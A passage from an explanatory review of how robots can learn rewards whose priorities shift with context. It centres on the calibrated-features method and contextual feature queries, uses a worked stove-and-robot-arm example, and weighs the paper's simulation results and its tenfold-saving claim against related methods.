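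Ghosal and colleagues analysed the same problem for classifiers. In a simplified setting with two contexts, they derived upper bounds on the error in the rarer one. The bound is higher for separate classifiers than for the two-stage method, by a factor that grows as $1/\sqrt{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of data from the common context. If the rare context supplies 1% of the data, this expression equals 10.

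A rule that turns the context into weights avoids splitting the data. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, learned such a rule from demonstrations. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of acting step by step. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. In a contextual MDP, the probabilities and the reward can both depend on a context $c$, which stays fixed during the task. In the simplest version, the reward is

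$$R_c(s) = c^\top W\phi(s) = \sum_j\sum_i c_j\,W_{ji}\,\phi_i(s),$$

where $W$ is a table of numbers with a row for each component of the context and a column for each feature. Every term multiplies a component of the context by a feature, so this reward contains every such interaction. For the stove, we can write the context as $(1-h,\,h)$ and use speed and distance as the features:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_c = (1-h)\,e + h\,(e+3d) = e+3hd.$$

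The first row holds the weights for a cold stove and the second row those for a hot one. A half-hot stove gets the average of the two rows, with weights of 1 on speed and 1.5 on distance, even if nobody has demonstrated anything at that heat.

To learn $W$, the method starts with a guess and finds the best behaviour under it in each context. The loss is how much higher this behaviour scores than the expert's under the guess, averaged over contexts. It is zero when the expert's behaviour is optimal in every context. Each step changes $W$ by the context multiplied by the difference between the two behaviours' features, so a demonstration beside a fully hot stove changes only the second row. In theory, the method can learn efficiently from a single demonstration per context.

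Belogolovsky and colleagues learned a rule that maps each context to a reward, and compared this with making the context part of the state and learning one ordinary reward. They expected both approaches to need a similar number of demonstrations, but the second has to plan over every combination of state and context. In a simulated world of 12 squares, the second approach's running time grew with the number of contexts, while the first's stayed the same.

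They also tested the method on the hospital records of 14,591 patients with sepsis. The context was seven facts about each patient, such as age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. The program had to predict which of five dose ranges of a blood-pressure drug the doctors chose. The linear rule matched the doctors' choice 45.2% of the time, and a neural network in place of $W$ matched it 83.7% of the time. Simple products of context and features were evidently not flexible enough.

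The sepsis result is weaker evidence that the context itself helped. A network that copied the doctors' actions without learning a reward agreed with them 73.1% of the time, but it received the context too. Two methods by Lee and colleagues had scored 80% and 79% on similar data, so the improvement over earlier work was small. Running the same reward learner without the seven facts would have been a better test.

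More recent work predicts a range of weights for each context. In *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026) studied drivers who don't always take the route that a ridesharing platform recommends. Their model uses the features of each road segment to predict a distribution of the costs that drivers attach to it. It learns only from the share of drivers who used each segment. The platform then uses the predictions to assign drivers to riders on road networks that were not in the training data. The squared gap between the expected and actual cost of an assignment was 1.6 to 25 times smaller with their method than with other methods that allow for risk. But the drivers were simulated, with preferences designed to depend on the road features. The result shows that the method can recover such a rule where one exists, but not how well real preferences follow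 one.

Sometimes the reward does not need to depend on the context. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a hidden context changes the effects of actions while the reward stays the same. For instance, a car turning at a junction has to behave differently in summer and winter, though the aim is to drive safely in both. The same could be true in the kitchen. If the state includes damage to the gripper and the reward penalises damage, the arm will move over a cold stove and around a hot one under the same reward. But the robot must be able to predict what the heat will do to its gripper. If it can't, or if its features describe only the arm's position, the reward has to depend on the heat.

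### Treating each context as a new task

Other methods treat a change of context as a change of task and try to make each new task quick to learn. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for good starting values $\theta$ for a reward network. From these values, a few training steps on a few demonstrations should produce a good reward for whichever task the demonstrations show. With a single step, the reward for task $T$ has the parameters

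$$\phi_T=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_T^{\text{train}}(\theta),$$

where $L_T^{\text{train}}$ measures how poorly a reward explains the demonstrations of $T$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The method picks the $\theta$ for which the adjusted rewards best explain a second set of demonstrations, added up over all the training tasks. This differs from learning an average reward, because $\theta$ only has to work well after the adjustment. In the kitchen, the initial weight on distance might lie between 0 and 3, and a demonstration would move it up or down.

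Xu and colleagues report that their method learned rewards from images in two domains with much less data than existing methods. But the training demonstrations must be sorted by task, and the new task must come from the same distribution as the training tasks. The method also doesn't explicitly represent the stove's heat. If the robot treats a hot stove as a new task, it needs another demonstration when the stove heats up.

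*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for sorting. One network infers a context variable $m$ from a demonstration $\tau$, and a second network computes a reward with $m$ as an input. Nobody specifies what $m$ should represent.

This method bears directly on whether an input is enough, because Yu and colleagues point out that the learned reward "could simply ignore" $m$. To prevent this, they add a term to the training objective based on the mutual information between $m$ and behaviour under the learned reward:

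$$I(m;\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(m\mid\tau)-\log p(m)\big].$$

This term measures how much easier it becomes to guess $m$ after seeing the behaviour. If $m$ has no effect on the reward, seeing the behaviour doesn't help to guess it, and the term is zero. The training score is therefore higher when different values of $m$ lead to recognisably different behaviour.

In one test by Yu and colleagues, a point had to travel around a barrier to a goal, and the goal's position differed between tasks. The system received one demonstration with a new goal. The researchers then moved the barrier to the other side, so that copying the demonstrated route no longer worked, and let the system practise with its learned reward. It scored −9.0, compared with an expert's −5.4. With a reward learned without a context variable, the score was −29.1, and programs that copied behaviour directly did about as badly.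 Yu and colleagues say that the reward learned without a context variable was an "average" of the tasks, much as a pooled reward mixes hot and cold stoves.

This is good evidence that a reward needs some information about the context when the goals differ. It is less informative about stoves, because the system infers $m$ from a demonstration, not from the state of the world. A robot that has seen one demonstration beside a hot stove can infer a suitable $m$, but nothing in the method changes $m$ when the stove cools.

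*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on the inferred context variable, partly because methods that use one can learn from existing demonstrations. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Zhao, Abbeel and James that multi-task pretraining, a simpler approach, can match or outperform meta-reinforcement learning with less computation. Multi-task pretraining first trains a network on several tasks together and then adjusts it to a new task.

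Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore used a multi-task method as their main comparison. It learns a description of the state that all training tasks share, and a separate small reward model, or head, for each task. The shared part can capture effects of context, but only if the answers reveal them, and for a fixed number of questions, each extra task means fewer answers per task. In one experiment, 100 questions were divided among 50 tasks, so each task had only two.

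### Changing the order of priorities

Context can also change which objective comes first. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) gives each context a lexicographic order of objectives, in which the second objective matters only among options that are equally good on the first. A car might put travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first in a busy city street, and avoiding rough surfaces first in a construction zone. If a place belongs to two contexts, a fixed ranking of the contexts determines which order applies.

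Their planner first computes a policy, or rule for choosing actions, for each context as if that context applied everywhere. It then uses each policy only where its context applies. This can send a robot in circles, since the robot may follow one area's policy into the next area, then follow that area's policy back. The planner therefore checks whether the robot can reach its goal from every state. If the robot can't, the planner recomputes the policies for lower-ranked contexts and keeps those for higher-ranked contexts fixed.

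Rustagi and colleagues tested this with a simulated underwater robot, a warehouse robot and a taxi. When the planner knew which context applied in each state, all three reached their goals in every trial. Without the repair step, they did so in 88%, 83% and 95% of trials. When the planner had to infer the contexts from ten expert demonstrations, the figures were 97%, 96% and 63%, and the taxi's results varied widely. The researchers attribute these failures to mistakes about which context applied.

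Even in the last test, the planner was given the order of objectives and the rewards for each context, so the experiments don't show that a robot could learn them from people. A strict order is also a poor fit for the stove example. If distance comes first when the stove is hot, the arm should take any amount of extra time to gain another centimetre. With a weighted sum, the arm could stop moving away once the extra distance was no longer worth the time.

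### What each design needs and what it can reuse

The designs differ most in who has to identify the context and in what the robot can keep when it learns a new task or works for a new person.

| Design | Who identifies the context | Data needed | What carries over to a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward per context | a person labels it, or an algorithm groups the data | enough for every context separately | nothing, unless the same context and priorities return |
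| One flexible reward over the whole state | nobody, but the state must include it | varied contexts, and possibly many answers | nothing by design |
| Rule from context to weights (Belogolovsky and colleagues) | the designer supplies it as a list of numbers | as little as one demonstration per context in theory, over many contexts | the rule, for new contexts with the same priorities |
| Starting values for quick learning (Xu and colleagues) | a person sorts the training demonstrations by task | many training tasks, then a few demonstrations | the starting values |
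| Inferred context variable (Yu and colleagues) | the system infers it from a demonstration | many unsorted demonstrations, then one more | the inference network and the reward network |
| Order of priorities (Rustagi and colleagues) | the designer, or the planner from demonstrations | ten demonstrations in the tests, with the orders already known | the map of contexts, if they keep their meaning |
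| Switching features on and off (Ghosal and colleagues) | a person marks the relevant features in some examples | marks on 10–20% of the annotated or training data | possibly the model that predicts relevance |

Suppose a robot has learned the table $W$ for one person, and a second person gives speed a weight of 2 instead of 1. Heat affects the importance of distance in the same way for both people. Both entries in the speed column of $W$, one for a cold stove and one for a hot stove, are wrong for the second person. If that person answers questions only beside a hot stove, the learner can correct the hot-stove row, but the method does not carry the correction over to the cold-stove row.

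A robot that had already learned how heat affects the importance of distance would need to learn only two weights from the second person, one for speed and one for distance. It could learn both beside a hot stove and then behave correctly beside a cold one. Ghosal and colleagues come closest to this, because they learn when a feature matters separately from what to do about it. But their method can only switch distance on or off, and it marks which features matter for one particular decision.

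## How do calibrated features keep preferences fixed while importance changes?

The entries of the table $W$ mix a person's priorities with the effect of heat. In a 2026 paper at the robotics conference HRI, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues learn the two separately. They assume that heat changes how much distance from the stove matters but not how much the person cares about safety. They also assume that this effect of heat doesn't depend on the person's priorities, since a cold stove makes distance irrelevant for a cautious person and a hurried one alike. Whether people's priorities are really this stable is an open question.

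### From a base feature to a calibrated feature

The method begins with base features, which are ordinary measurements such as the arm's horizontal distance from the stove. For each base feature that depends on context, a small neural network $g_i$ takes in the feature's value and the whole state, and outputs a new number between 0 and 1:

$$\phi'_i(s) = g_i\big(\phi_i(s),\, s\big).$$

This is the calibrated feature. A value of 1 means that the robot fully respects the concern behind the feature, and 0 means that it doesn't respect it at all. The robot then learns a reward on top of the calibrated features, usually a weighted sum:

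$$R_\theta(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi'_i(s).$$

The weights $\theta$ represent the person's high-level preferences and stay the same in every context. Context can affect the reward only by changing the value of a calibrated feature.

In the simulations of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, each network has three layers of 32 units, or about 3,000 adjustable numbers. Its input is the 23 numbers of the state plus the base feature, such as the distance from the gripper to the stove. The network could work out this distance from the two positions, but supplying it means that the network doesn't have to learn geometry from people's answers. Nobody has to mark heat as the context, but the network then has to learn from the answers that heat affects the importance of stove distance and that the sharpness of a utensil, for example, does not. If the user knows that a feature doesn't depend on context,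 the robot can keep the base feature and ask no questions about it.

### The stove function, worked through

To test the method on simulated people, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues wrote down the relationship that the network for stove distance should learn. With distance $\phi$ and heat $c$, it is

$$\phi'(\phi,c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c=0,\\[2pt] \operatorname{clip}\big((\phi+1)^2+2(c-1)^2-3\big) & \text{if } c>0,\end{cases}$$

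where "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. At a distance of 0.5 and a heat of 0.25, for instance, the formula gives $2.25 + 1.125 - 3 = 0.375$.

| Distance from stove | Off | Heat 0.25 | Heat 0.5 | Full heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The column for a cold stove contains only 1s because a calibrated feature measures how well the robot respects the concern, not its distance from the stove. When there is no heat to avoid, the robot respects the concern wherever it puts its arm. Any other constant would lead to the same choice of position beside a cold stove, since it would cancel when the robot compares two positions. The constant's value matters when the options differ in heat. If the robot could switch the stove off while its arm was over the burner, the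 calibrated feature would rise from 0 to 1, so switching it off would increase the reward.

Suppose the person gives stove distance a weight of 2 and directness a weight of 1, as in the first example, and that directness doesn't depend on context. The robot can put its arm over the burner, off to one side, or at the far edge of the counter.

| Position | Distance | Directness | Reward, stove off | Reward, heat 0.25 | Reward, full heat |
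|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the burner | 0.1 | 0.9 | **2.90** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Off to one side | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.40 | **2.40** | 0.88 |
| Far edge | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.20 | 2.20 | **2.20** |

The highest reward in each column is in bold. The arm passes straight over a cold stove, keeps some distance from a warm one and stays much further from a hot one, although the weights are 2 and 1 throughout. Someone in more of a hurry might weight distance at 1 and directness at 3. With the same calibrated feature, the arm would then pass over the burner at every temperature. That path would score just as poorly on stove distance as before, but directness matters more to this person.

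The last column also shows a weakness of this particular function, though not of the method. At full heat, the function gives 0 to every distance below about 0.73 and only 0.24 to the position off to one side. If something blocks the far edge, going over the burner scores 0.90 and going to the side scores 0.88, so the robot picks the more dangerous position. A person could correct this by answering that the side position respects stove distance better, which would teach the network to separate the two more widely. But a calibrated feature can't go below 0, so it needs to keep part of its range to separate bad positions from worse ones.

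### Why the network does not output a weight

A simpler design would have the network output a weight $w(c)$ for each context and multiply it by the distance, which is how the table $W$ works. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues stress that their network reshapes the feature instead. Under the stove function, at a heat of 0.25, moving the arm from 0.5 to 0.75 is worth 0.625, and moving it from 0.75 to 1 is worth nothing, because 0.75 is already far enough. At full heat, the first step is worth 0.06 and the second 0.94. A weight that depends only on heat cannot produce either pattern, because the two steps are equally long and would be worth the same at any given heat.

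People seem to want rules of this form. One participant in the user study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues imagined a circle around the stove and didn't care where the robot's hand was outside it. Another wanted the hand at least half the width of the countertop away whenever the stove was on at all. If the reward were simply a weight times distance, it would keep increasing as the hand moved beyond the distance either person cared about.

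More exactly, heat changes importance in this function by gradually increasing the distance that the robot must keep from the stove. Directly over the burner, where $\phi = 0$, the calibrated value is 0 at any heat above zero, and at the far edge it is 1. The difference in value between the worst and best positions is therefore the same for a barely warm stove as for a red-hot one. But the distance needed to reach the full value of 1 rises from 0.41 when the stove first comes on to 1 at full heat. Other functions could make the difference in value grow with heat, and the network can learn those too.

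Because the calibrated feature runs from 0 to 1, its weight $\theta_i$ is the difference in reward between violating the concern completely and respecting it completely. Without a fixed range, a weight of 2 on a feature that reaches 0.5 would be indistinguishable from a weight of 1 on a feature that reaches 1. Even with a fixed range, the weight and the feature are hard to separate using a person's overall preferences. Someone who sends the arm around a hot stove may care a lot about safety or may think the arm was too close. Telling these apart requires a different kind of question.

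### Asking about one feature at a time

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call this question a contextual feature query. The robot shows a person two states and names one feature. If the feature is stove distance, the person picks the state in which the robot "better respects the feature of stove distance given its context", or answers "States are equal".

The person judges which of two states respects stove distance better, not which state they would rather have. Suppose the robot's arm is over a hot burner on the quickest route in one state, and far from the burner on a slow route in the other. A person in a hurry might prefer the quick route and still say the robot respects stove distance better on the slow one. So if the person manages to set speed aside, their answer doesn't depend on how they rank speed against safety.

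The two states can differ in position, in context or in both. Someone who thinks as the stove function prescribes would give these answers:

| State 1 | State 2 | Calibrated values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 0.5, heat 0.25 | Distance 0.5, full heat | 0.375 and 0 | State 1 |
| Distance 0.1, stove off | Distance 0.8, stove off | 1 and 1 | equal |
| Distance 0.1, stove off | Distance 1, full heat | 1 and 1 | equal |
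| Distance 0.8, full heat, holding a knife | Distance 0.8, full heat, holding a spoon | 0.24 and 0.24 | equal |

From the pair in the top row, the network can learn that more heat calls for more distance. The other pairs show why "equal" is a useful answer. When the person judges two positions beside a cold stove equal, the network learns that distance doesn't matter there. When only the utensil differs, it learns from the same answer that sharpness is irrelevant to stove distance. Comparing a cold stove with a hot one puts the two contexts on a common scale, so the network learns to give a position over a cold burner the top value rather than an arbitrary constant.

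Much of what the calibrated features learn may come from these comparisons across contexts. In the user study, the stove had eight heat levels. If each is equally likely, about 23 of 100 random pairs include a cold stove, but only one or two have a cold stove in both states.

In the simulations, heat could take any value between 0 and 1, so a random draw would almost never produce a stove that was completely off. Yet the stove function changes abruptly at zero heat. Directly over the burner, its value is 1 when the heat is 0, but 0 when the heat is 0.01. A network could therefore fit nearly all its training pairs without learning that distance stops mattering when the stove is off. This probably explains part of the coverage problem from the previous section.

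### Fitting the calibrated feature to the answers

The Bradley-Terry model turns the answers into a calibrated feature much as it turns ordinary preferences into a reward. The probability that a person picks $s_1$ over $s_2$, $P(s_1 \succ s_2)$, depends on the difference between their calibrated values.

The label $y$ is 1 if the person picks $s_1$, 0 if they pick $s_2$ and 0.5 if they answer "equal". Over a set of answers $D$, the loss is

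$$\ell(D)=\sum_{(s_1,s_2,y)\in D}\big[-y\log P(s_1\succ s_2)-(1-y)\log P(s_2\succ s_1)\big].$$

A choice pushes the two values apart. For an "equal" answer, the loss is lowest when $P$ is one half, which happens only when the two values are the same, so the answer pulls them together. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues put the "equal" answers in a separate term with its own weight:

$$L=\frac{1}{|D|}\Big(\lambda\,\ell(D^{\text{equal}})+\ell(D^{\text{choice}})\Big).$$

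After tuning, they set $\lambda$ to 10. Suppose the network starts by copying the base feature, so it gives 0.1 and 0.8 to two positions beside a cold stove. It then predicts that the person will pick the further one 67% of the time. If the person does, the answer pushes the values apart with a strength of 0.33, which is one minus the predicted probability. If the person answers "equal", the answer pulls the values together with a strength of only 0.17 (0.67 minus 0.5), and the pull weakens as the values approach each other. Multiplying this pull by 10 helps keep the calibrated feature flat where the person sees no difference, even if nearby choices push it into a slope.

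Without an "equal" button, people would have to guess. If they picked each state half the time, their answers would pull the values together on average, but each answer would push the values in a random direction, so the network would need many more answers.

A small penalty on large outputs keeps the network's outputs from growing indefinitely when a person always picks the same state. During training, the network can output any positive number, and the software rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest outputs seen in training. If the outputs had to stay between 0 and 1 from the start, they could never differ by more than 1, and the model could never predict a choice with more than 73% confidence. But the simulated people pick the better state 88% of the time even when the true values differ by only 0.1.

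Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also point out that comparisons reveal the order of values but not the values themselves. Random errors give some information about the gaps between values, because people make more mistakes when two values are close. But a linear reward depends on the exact values. If the network gives 0.8 instead of 0.5 to a position that half respects the preferred distance, it may still rank all distances correctly, but the robot becomes too willing to trade distance for speed.

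### Learning the preferences on top

After calibrating the features, the robot freezes them and asks ordinary preference questions, such as which of two states the person would rather see. It fits $R_\theta$ to the answers, again using the Bradley-Terry model, and changes only the weights $\theta$. The simulations had three weights, one for each feature.

The second person from the previous section has different priorities from the robot's first teacher. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 1 on each feature and asks this person to choose between two positions beside a fully hot stove, the far edge and off to one side. The calibrated distances of these positions are 1 and 0.24, and their directness values are 0.2 and 0.4. The robot predicts a 64% chance that the person will pick the far edge. If they do, a step of size one adds 0.28 to the weight on distance and subtracts 0.07 from the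 weight on directness. After varied questions like this, the robot can also choose correctly beside a cold stove.

A robot can't learn how much a person cares about distance from a hot stove by asking only about cold ones. If every preference question shows two positions beside a cold stove, both calibrated distances are 1, so no answer can change the robot's initial guess for the weight on distance. The questions therefore need to include contexts in which each concern can be violated. The random pairs that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use usually include such contexts, since the two states in a pair can differ in heat as well as in the position of the arm.

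The general form of the loss for this stage again has a separate term for "equal" answers, but a linear reward on calibrated features did best when the software replaced pairs that the simulated person judged equal with new ones. This makes sense with only three weights to fit. In the first stage an "equal" answer can show that something is irrelevant, but here it shows only that two totals balance.

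### The forerunner: teaching features before rewards

The idea of teaching features separately comes from earlier work by Bobu, who also co-wrote the calibrated-features paper. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) considers a robot that carries a cup over a laptop until a person pushes its arm aside. If the robot's features don't include distance from the laptop, no set of weights can properly explain the push. The robot first has to detect that a feature is missing, then ask the person to teach it that feature, and only then update its reward.

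*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives a longer account of the method and explains how the robot detects a missing feature. The robot compares the person's push with the most efficient push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If a much gentler push would have been enough, the person was probably trying to change something that the robot doesn't measure.

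The person teaches the feature with feature traces. To give a trace, they guide the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. The feature's value should fall at every step, so each state should have a higher value than all the later ones. A trace of 39 states, the average length in one of the experiments, provides 741 comparisons. Bobu and colleagues decided against asking people to put a number on each state because people are unreliable at quantifying their preferences and the robot would need a great many numbers.

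Bobu and colleagues' method already contains both parts of the later loss. A Bradley-Terry model compares feature values along each trace. By default, the method also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one, and a separate term with its own weight pulls the start values together and the end values together. The main difference is that Bobu and colleagues assume these equalities from the way people give traces, while Forsey-Smerek and colleagues get them from people's answers.

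Feature traces can't produce a reward by themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes them as purely supplementary feedback, because knowing how to measure distance from a laptop doesn't reveal how much anyone cares about that distance. Contextual feature queries have the same limitation, so both methods need two stages.

Bobu and colleagues argue that teaching features separately from the reward should help, because a demonstration has to show both what matters and how to trade it off, and it reveals only the total reward of a whole movement. A trace covers one feature and can pass through bad states that a good demonstration would avoid. In tests on a real arm with one missing feature, their method learned more accurate rewards than a neural network that learned from demonstrations and received the same known features. Rewards built on features that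 twelve people taught to a simulated arm were also more accurate than the network's, even though the network had expert demonstrations from the real arm. All twelve people had a technical background, and the researchers had described the features to them. The later paper adds a harder test, in which the robot starts with no features. The method did better in most cases, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features.

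Traces are awkward for teaching the effect of context. The arm moves during a trace but the stove's heat stays the same, so a trace contains no comparison between a hot stove and a cold one. The default assumption about starting points makes this worse by giving a position over a cold burner the same value as one over a hot burner. People can correct this by rating the start and end of a trace, but traces were meant to avoid numerical ratings.

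*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes another way around the problem. In one scenario, a robot has to avoid a laptop when it carries an open cup but not when it carries a closed one. The researchers gave ordinary traces for the open cup and "no preference" traces for the closed one, which work much like a series of "equal" answers. They generated the traces themselves, so the scenario doesn't show whether other people would find giving such traces natural. The approach resembles a proposal by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues to draw on feature traces to collect dense data within a single important context, such as a stove that is off.

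### What the method takes for granted

Contextual feature queries make sense only if the robot already has a feature that a person can understand by name, because people can't judge whether a robot respects an unnamed output of a neural network. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation and suggest that a language model could write the base features as code, as in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025).

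*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) goes further by using a language model to edit the features themselves. When a person objects that the robot might spill coffee on a laptop, the model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, widen it to cover all electronics and remove a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. These edits could supply named features for calibration, but they don't replace it, because the model can only keep or remove a feature, and when the cup is half full the feature should count only partly.

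The context must also be part of the state. The network can learn that heat matters without anyone labelling it as context, but only if heat is one of its inputs. Otherwise, the calibrated feature has the same problem of hidden context.

The positions of objects must also vary in the training data. In the simulated scenes, the stove, the laptop and the human never moved. The network receives both the distance from the stove and the position of the gripper, and because the stove was always in the same place, it could use either to fit the answers. A network that relied on the gripper's position could go wrong in a kitchen with a different layout, even though its base feature would still measure the distance correctly.

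Each feature has its own calibration, so the number of questions grows with the number of features that depend on context. The simulations used 100 contextual feature queries per feature. But the robot can reuse a calibrated feature in a new task and combine it with features it learns later, without retraining. A single calibration can also depend on several conditions, because the network receives the whole state. For example, one participant wanted the hand further from a hotter stove except when it was holding a spatula, and a network could learn this exception if the state recorded the utensil.

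Using one person's calibration for somebody else is riskier. In the kitchen examples, both people agreed that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off and differed only in their weights. But one participant in the user study wanted the arm to stay away from the space directly above the stove even when it was off. The stove function is wrong for that person. It equals 1 at every position when the stove is off, so it can't make one position better than another, whatever the value of $\theta$. The robot would have to ask that person a new set of contextual feature queries.

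## How well do calibrated features work, and can people teach them?

Contextual feature queries take a person's time, so they are worth asking only if they improve the rewards the robot learns afterwards. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested whether they do on simulated people, whose true rewards were known, and then asked twelve real people to teach calibrated features. The figures below are from the June 2025 version of their paper.

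### Three tabletops and ten unseen rewards

The simulations place a robot arm at a table with a stove, a laptop and a person. The arm carries a different object in each of three scenes, and each scene has three features, one of which is distance from the stove. For a block, which may be light or heavy, the other two features are distance from the laptop and height above the table. For a cup, which may be empty or full, they are distance from the laptop and uprightness. For a utensil, which may be blunt or sharp, they are distance from the person and pointing direction.

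A simulated person is a set of three weights, one for each feature, chosen from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. This gives 125 possible people, and the researchers set ten aside for testing. The software answers questions for these people using the Bradley-Terry model. When two states differ by 0.5 in reward, it picks the worse one about once in 22,000 questions.

The main comparison is with the multi-task method, which has one shared network and a separate head for each training reward. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues adapted it from 2022 work by Yamada and colleagues to learn from preference questions, and tried it with 1, 10, 25 and 50 training rewards.

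Both methods had the same number of questions to prepare with. They then learned each of the ten unseen rewards from a few more preference questions. With calibrated features, this meant fitting three weights. The multi-task method trained a new head with 32 units and could also adjust the shared network. The researchers used this larger head to give the multi-task method the best possible chance.

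Accuracy is the share of random pairs of test states that the learned reward ranks correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers generated 10,000 random states per scene, kept 20% for testing and repeated everything with six random seeds. Each test used 1,000 pairs.

In the first experiment, only one feature depended on context. Each method had 100 preparatory questions, and the calibrated-features method used all of them on that feature. In the second, all three features depended on context, and the calibrated-features method split 300 questions evenly among them. The table shows accuracy after 5 and 10 preference questions and includes the best multi-task variant for each setting.

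| Scene | Features that depend on context | Calibrated, 5 questions | Multi-task, 5 questions | Calibrated, 10 questions | Multi-task, 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | stove distance | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block | table height | 80.4% | 66.3% | 84.4% | 69.7% |
| Block | laptop distance | 79.4% | 66.5% | 82.8% | 70.5% |
| Block | all three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
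| Cup | stove distance | 74.7% | 65.3% | 81.3% | 69.2% |
| Cup | cup angle | 76.3% | 66.0% | 83.5% | 68.8% |
| Cup | laptop distance | 81.4% | 69.0% | 84.0% | 73.1% |
| Cup | all three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | stove distance | 85.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
| Utensil | human distance | 82.7% | 69.1% | 85.3% | 76.2% |
| Utensil | pointing at human | 80.2% | 74.3% | 82.5% | 77.2% |
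| Utensil | all three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

Calibrated features did better than the multi-task method in every row. The paper's headline figure of "up to 15%" comes from the first row, where the gap after five questions is 14.9 percentage points. The average gap after five questions is 11.7 points when one feature depends on context and 6.6 when all three do. It narrows because the multi-task method's average accuracy rises from 68% to 74%, while calibrated features stay at 80%. The second experiment uses 300 preparatory questions instead of 100, so the variant with ten training rewards has 30 questions per reward instead of 10.

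An accuracy of 80% still allows a large error in the weights. If the differences between states were spread evenly in all directions, 80% would correspond to an angle of 36 degrees between the learned weights and the true ones. For a person who cares equally about two features, this is like giving one a weight of 1 and the other 0.16.

Results from the block scene may slightly overstate the method's advantage, because Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tuned both methods there and chose the settings for the final stage by accuracy on the same ten test rewards. When one feature depended on context, the average advantage after five questions was 14.0 points in the block scene, 10.7 in the cup scene and 10.6 in the utensil scene, so the two lower figures are safer estimates.

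### Which questions the tenfold saving counts

According to the paper's abstract, calibrated features need a tenth as many preference queries as the multi-task method to reach the same accuracy. This figure includes only the queries that teach a new reward, not the 100 or 300 preparatory queries that both methods need.

The table above is consistent with calibrated features needing far fewer questions. In all twelve rows, they are more accurate after 5 questions than the multi-task method is after 10, so they need less than half as many questions to reach the same accuracy. But a person who has to answer all the questions will care about the total. Suppose each new reward takes 10 questions with calibrated features and 100 with the multi-task method. The totals would then be as follows.

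| Rewards to learn | Calibrated, one context-dependent feature | Multi-task, one | Calibrated, three context-dependent features | Multi-task, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 200 | 310 | 400 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,100 | 400 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 1,300 | 10,300 |

The saving is less than a quarter for a single reward with three context-dependent features. It approaches tenfold only when the robot learns many rewards from the same calibrated features, either because one person gives it many tasks or because many people agree on how heat changes the importance of distance.

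The multi-task method did best with 10 or 25 training rewards in most of the harder settings, so its preparatory questions need answers that reflect many different priorities, while one person can answer all the contextual feature queries. The researchers also had to prepare the multi-task method again for each combination of context-dependent features, but they could reuse the same three calibrated features throughout a scene.

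The count of preference questions omits pairs that the simulated person judged equal, because the software replaced them. A real person would still have to look at those pairs, but this makes little difference, since on average only 44 of 1,000 random test pairs were close enough to count as equal.

### What the simulated people make easy

The simulated people's rewards are weighted sums of calibrated features, the form the method assumes. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover such a reward from few answers when one exists, but they can't show that real people's rewards have this form. For example, if being in a hurry made someone less careful about a hot stove as well as keener on speed, no fixed set of weights would describe that person, and the simulation included no one like that.

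The simulated people are also unusually good at answering. When asked whether the robot respects stove distance, they consider only stove distance and ignore how much they like the rest of the scene. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticises research on human feedback for usually assuming fixed preferences and a constant level of noise, and argues that models of feedback should be personal, contextual and adaptive. The simulated people partly meet this demand because their weights differ from person to person and they respond to context, but their weights never change and their error rate always follows one formula.

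In another respect, they are stranger than real people. In the second experiment, 98 of the 125 possible people have at least one negative weight, which means they want the robot to violate that concern, for example by holding its arm over a hot burner. This makes the test broad, but it may exaggerate the advantage of calibrated features in practice. A designer could assume that nobody wants the arm near a hot stove and start with equal positive weights, which would make the reward roughly right before the first question.

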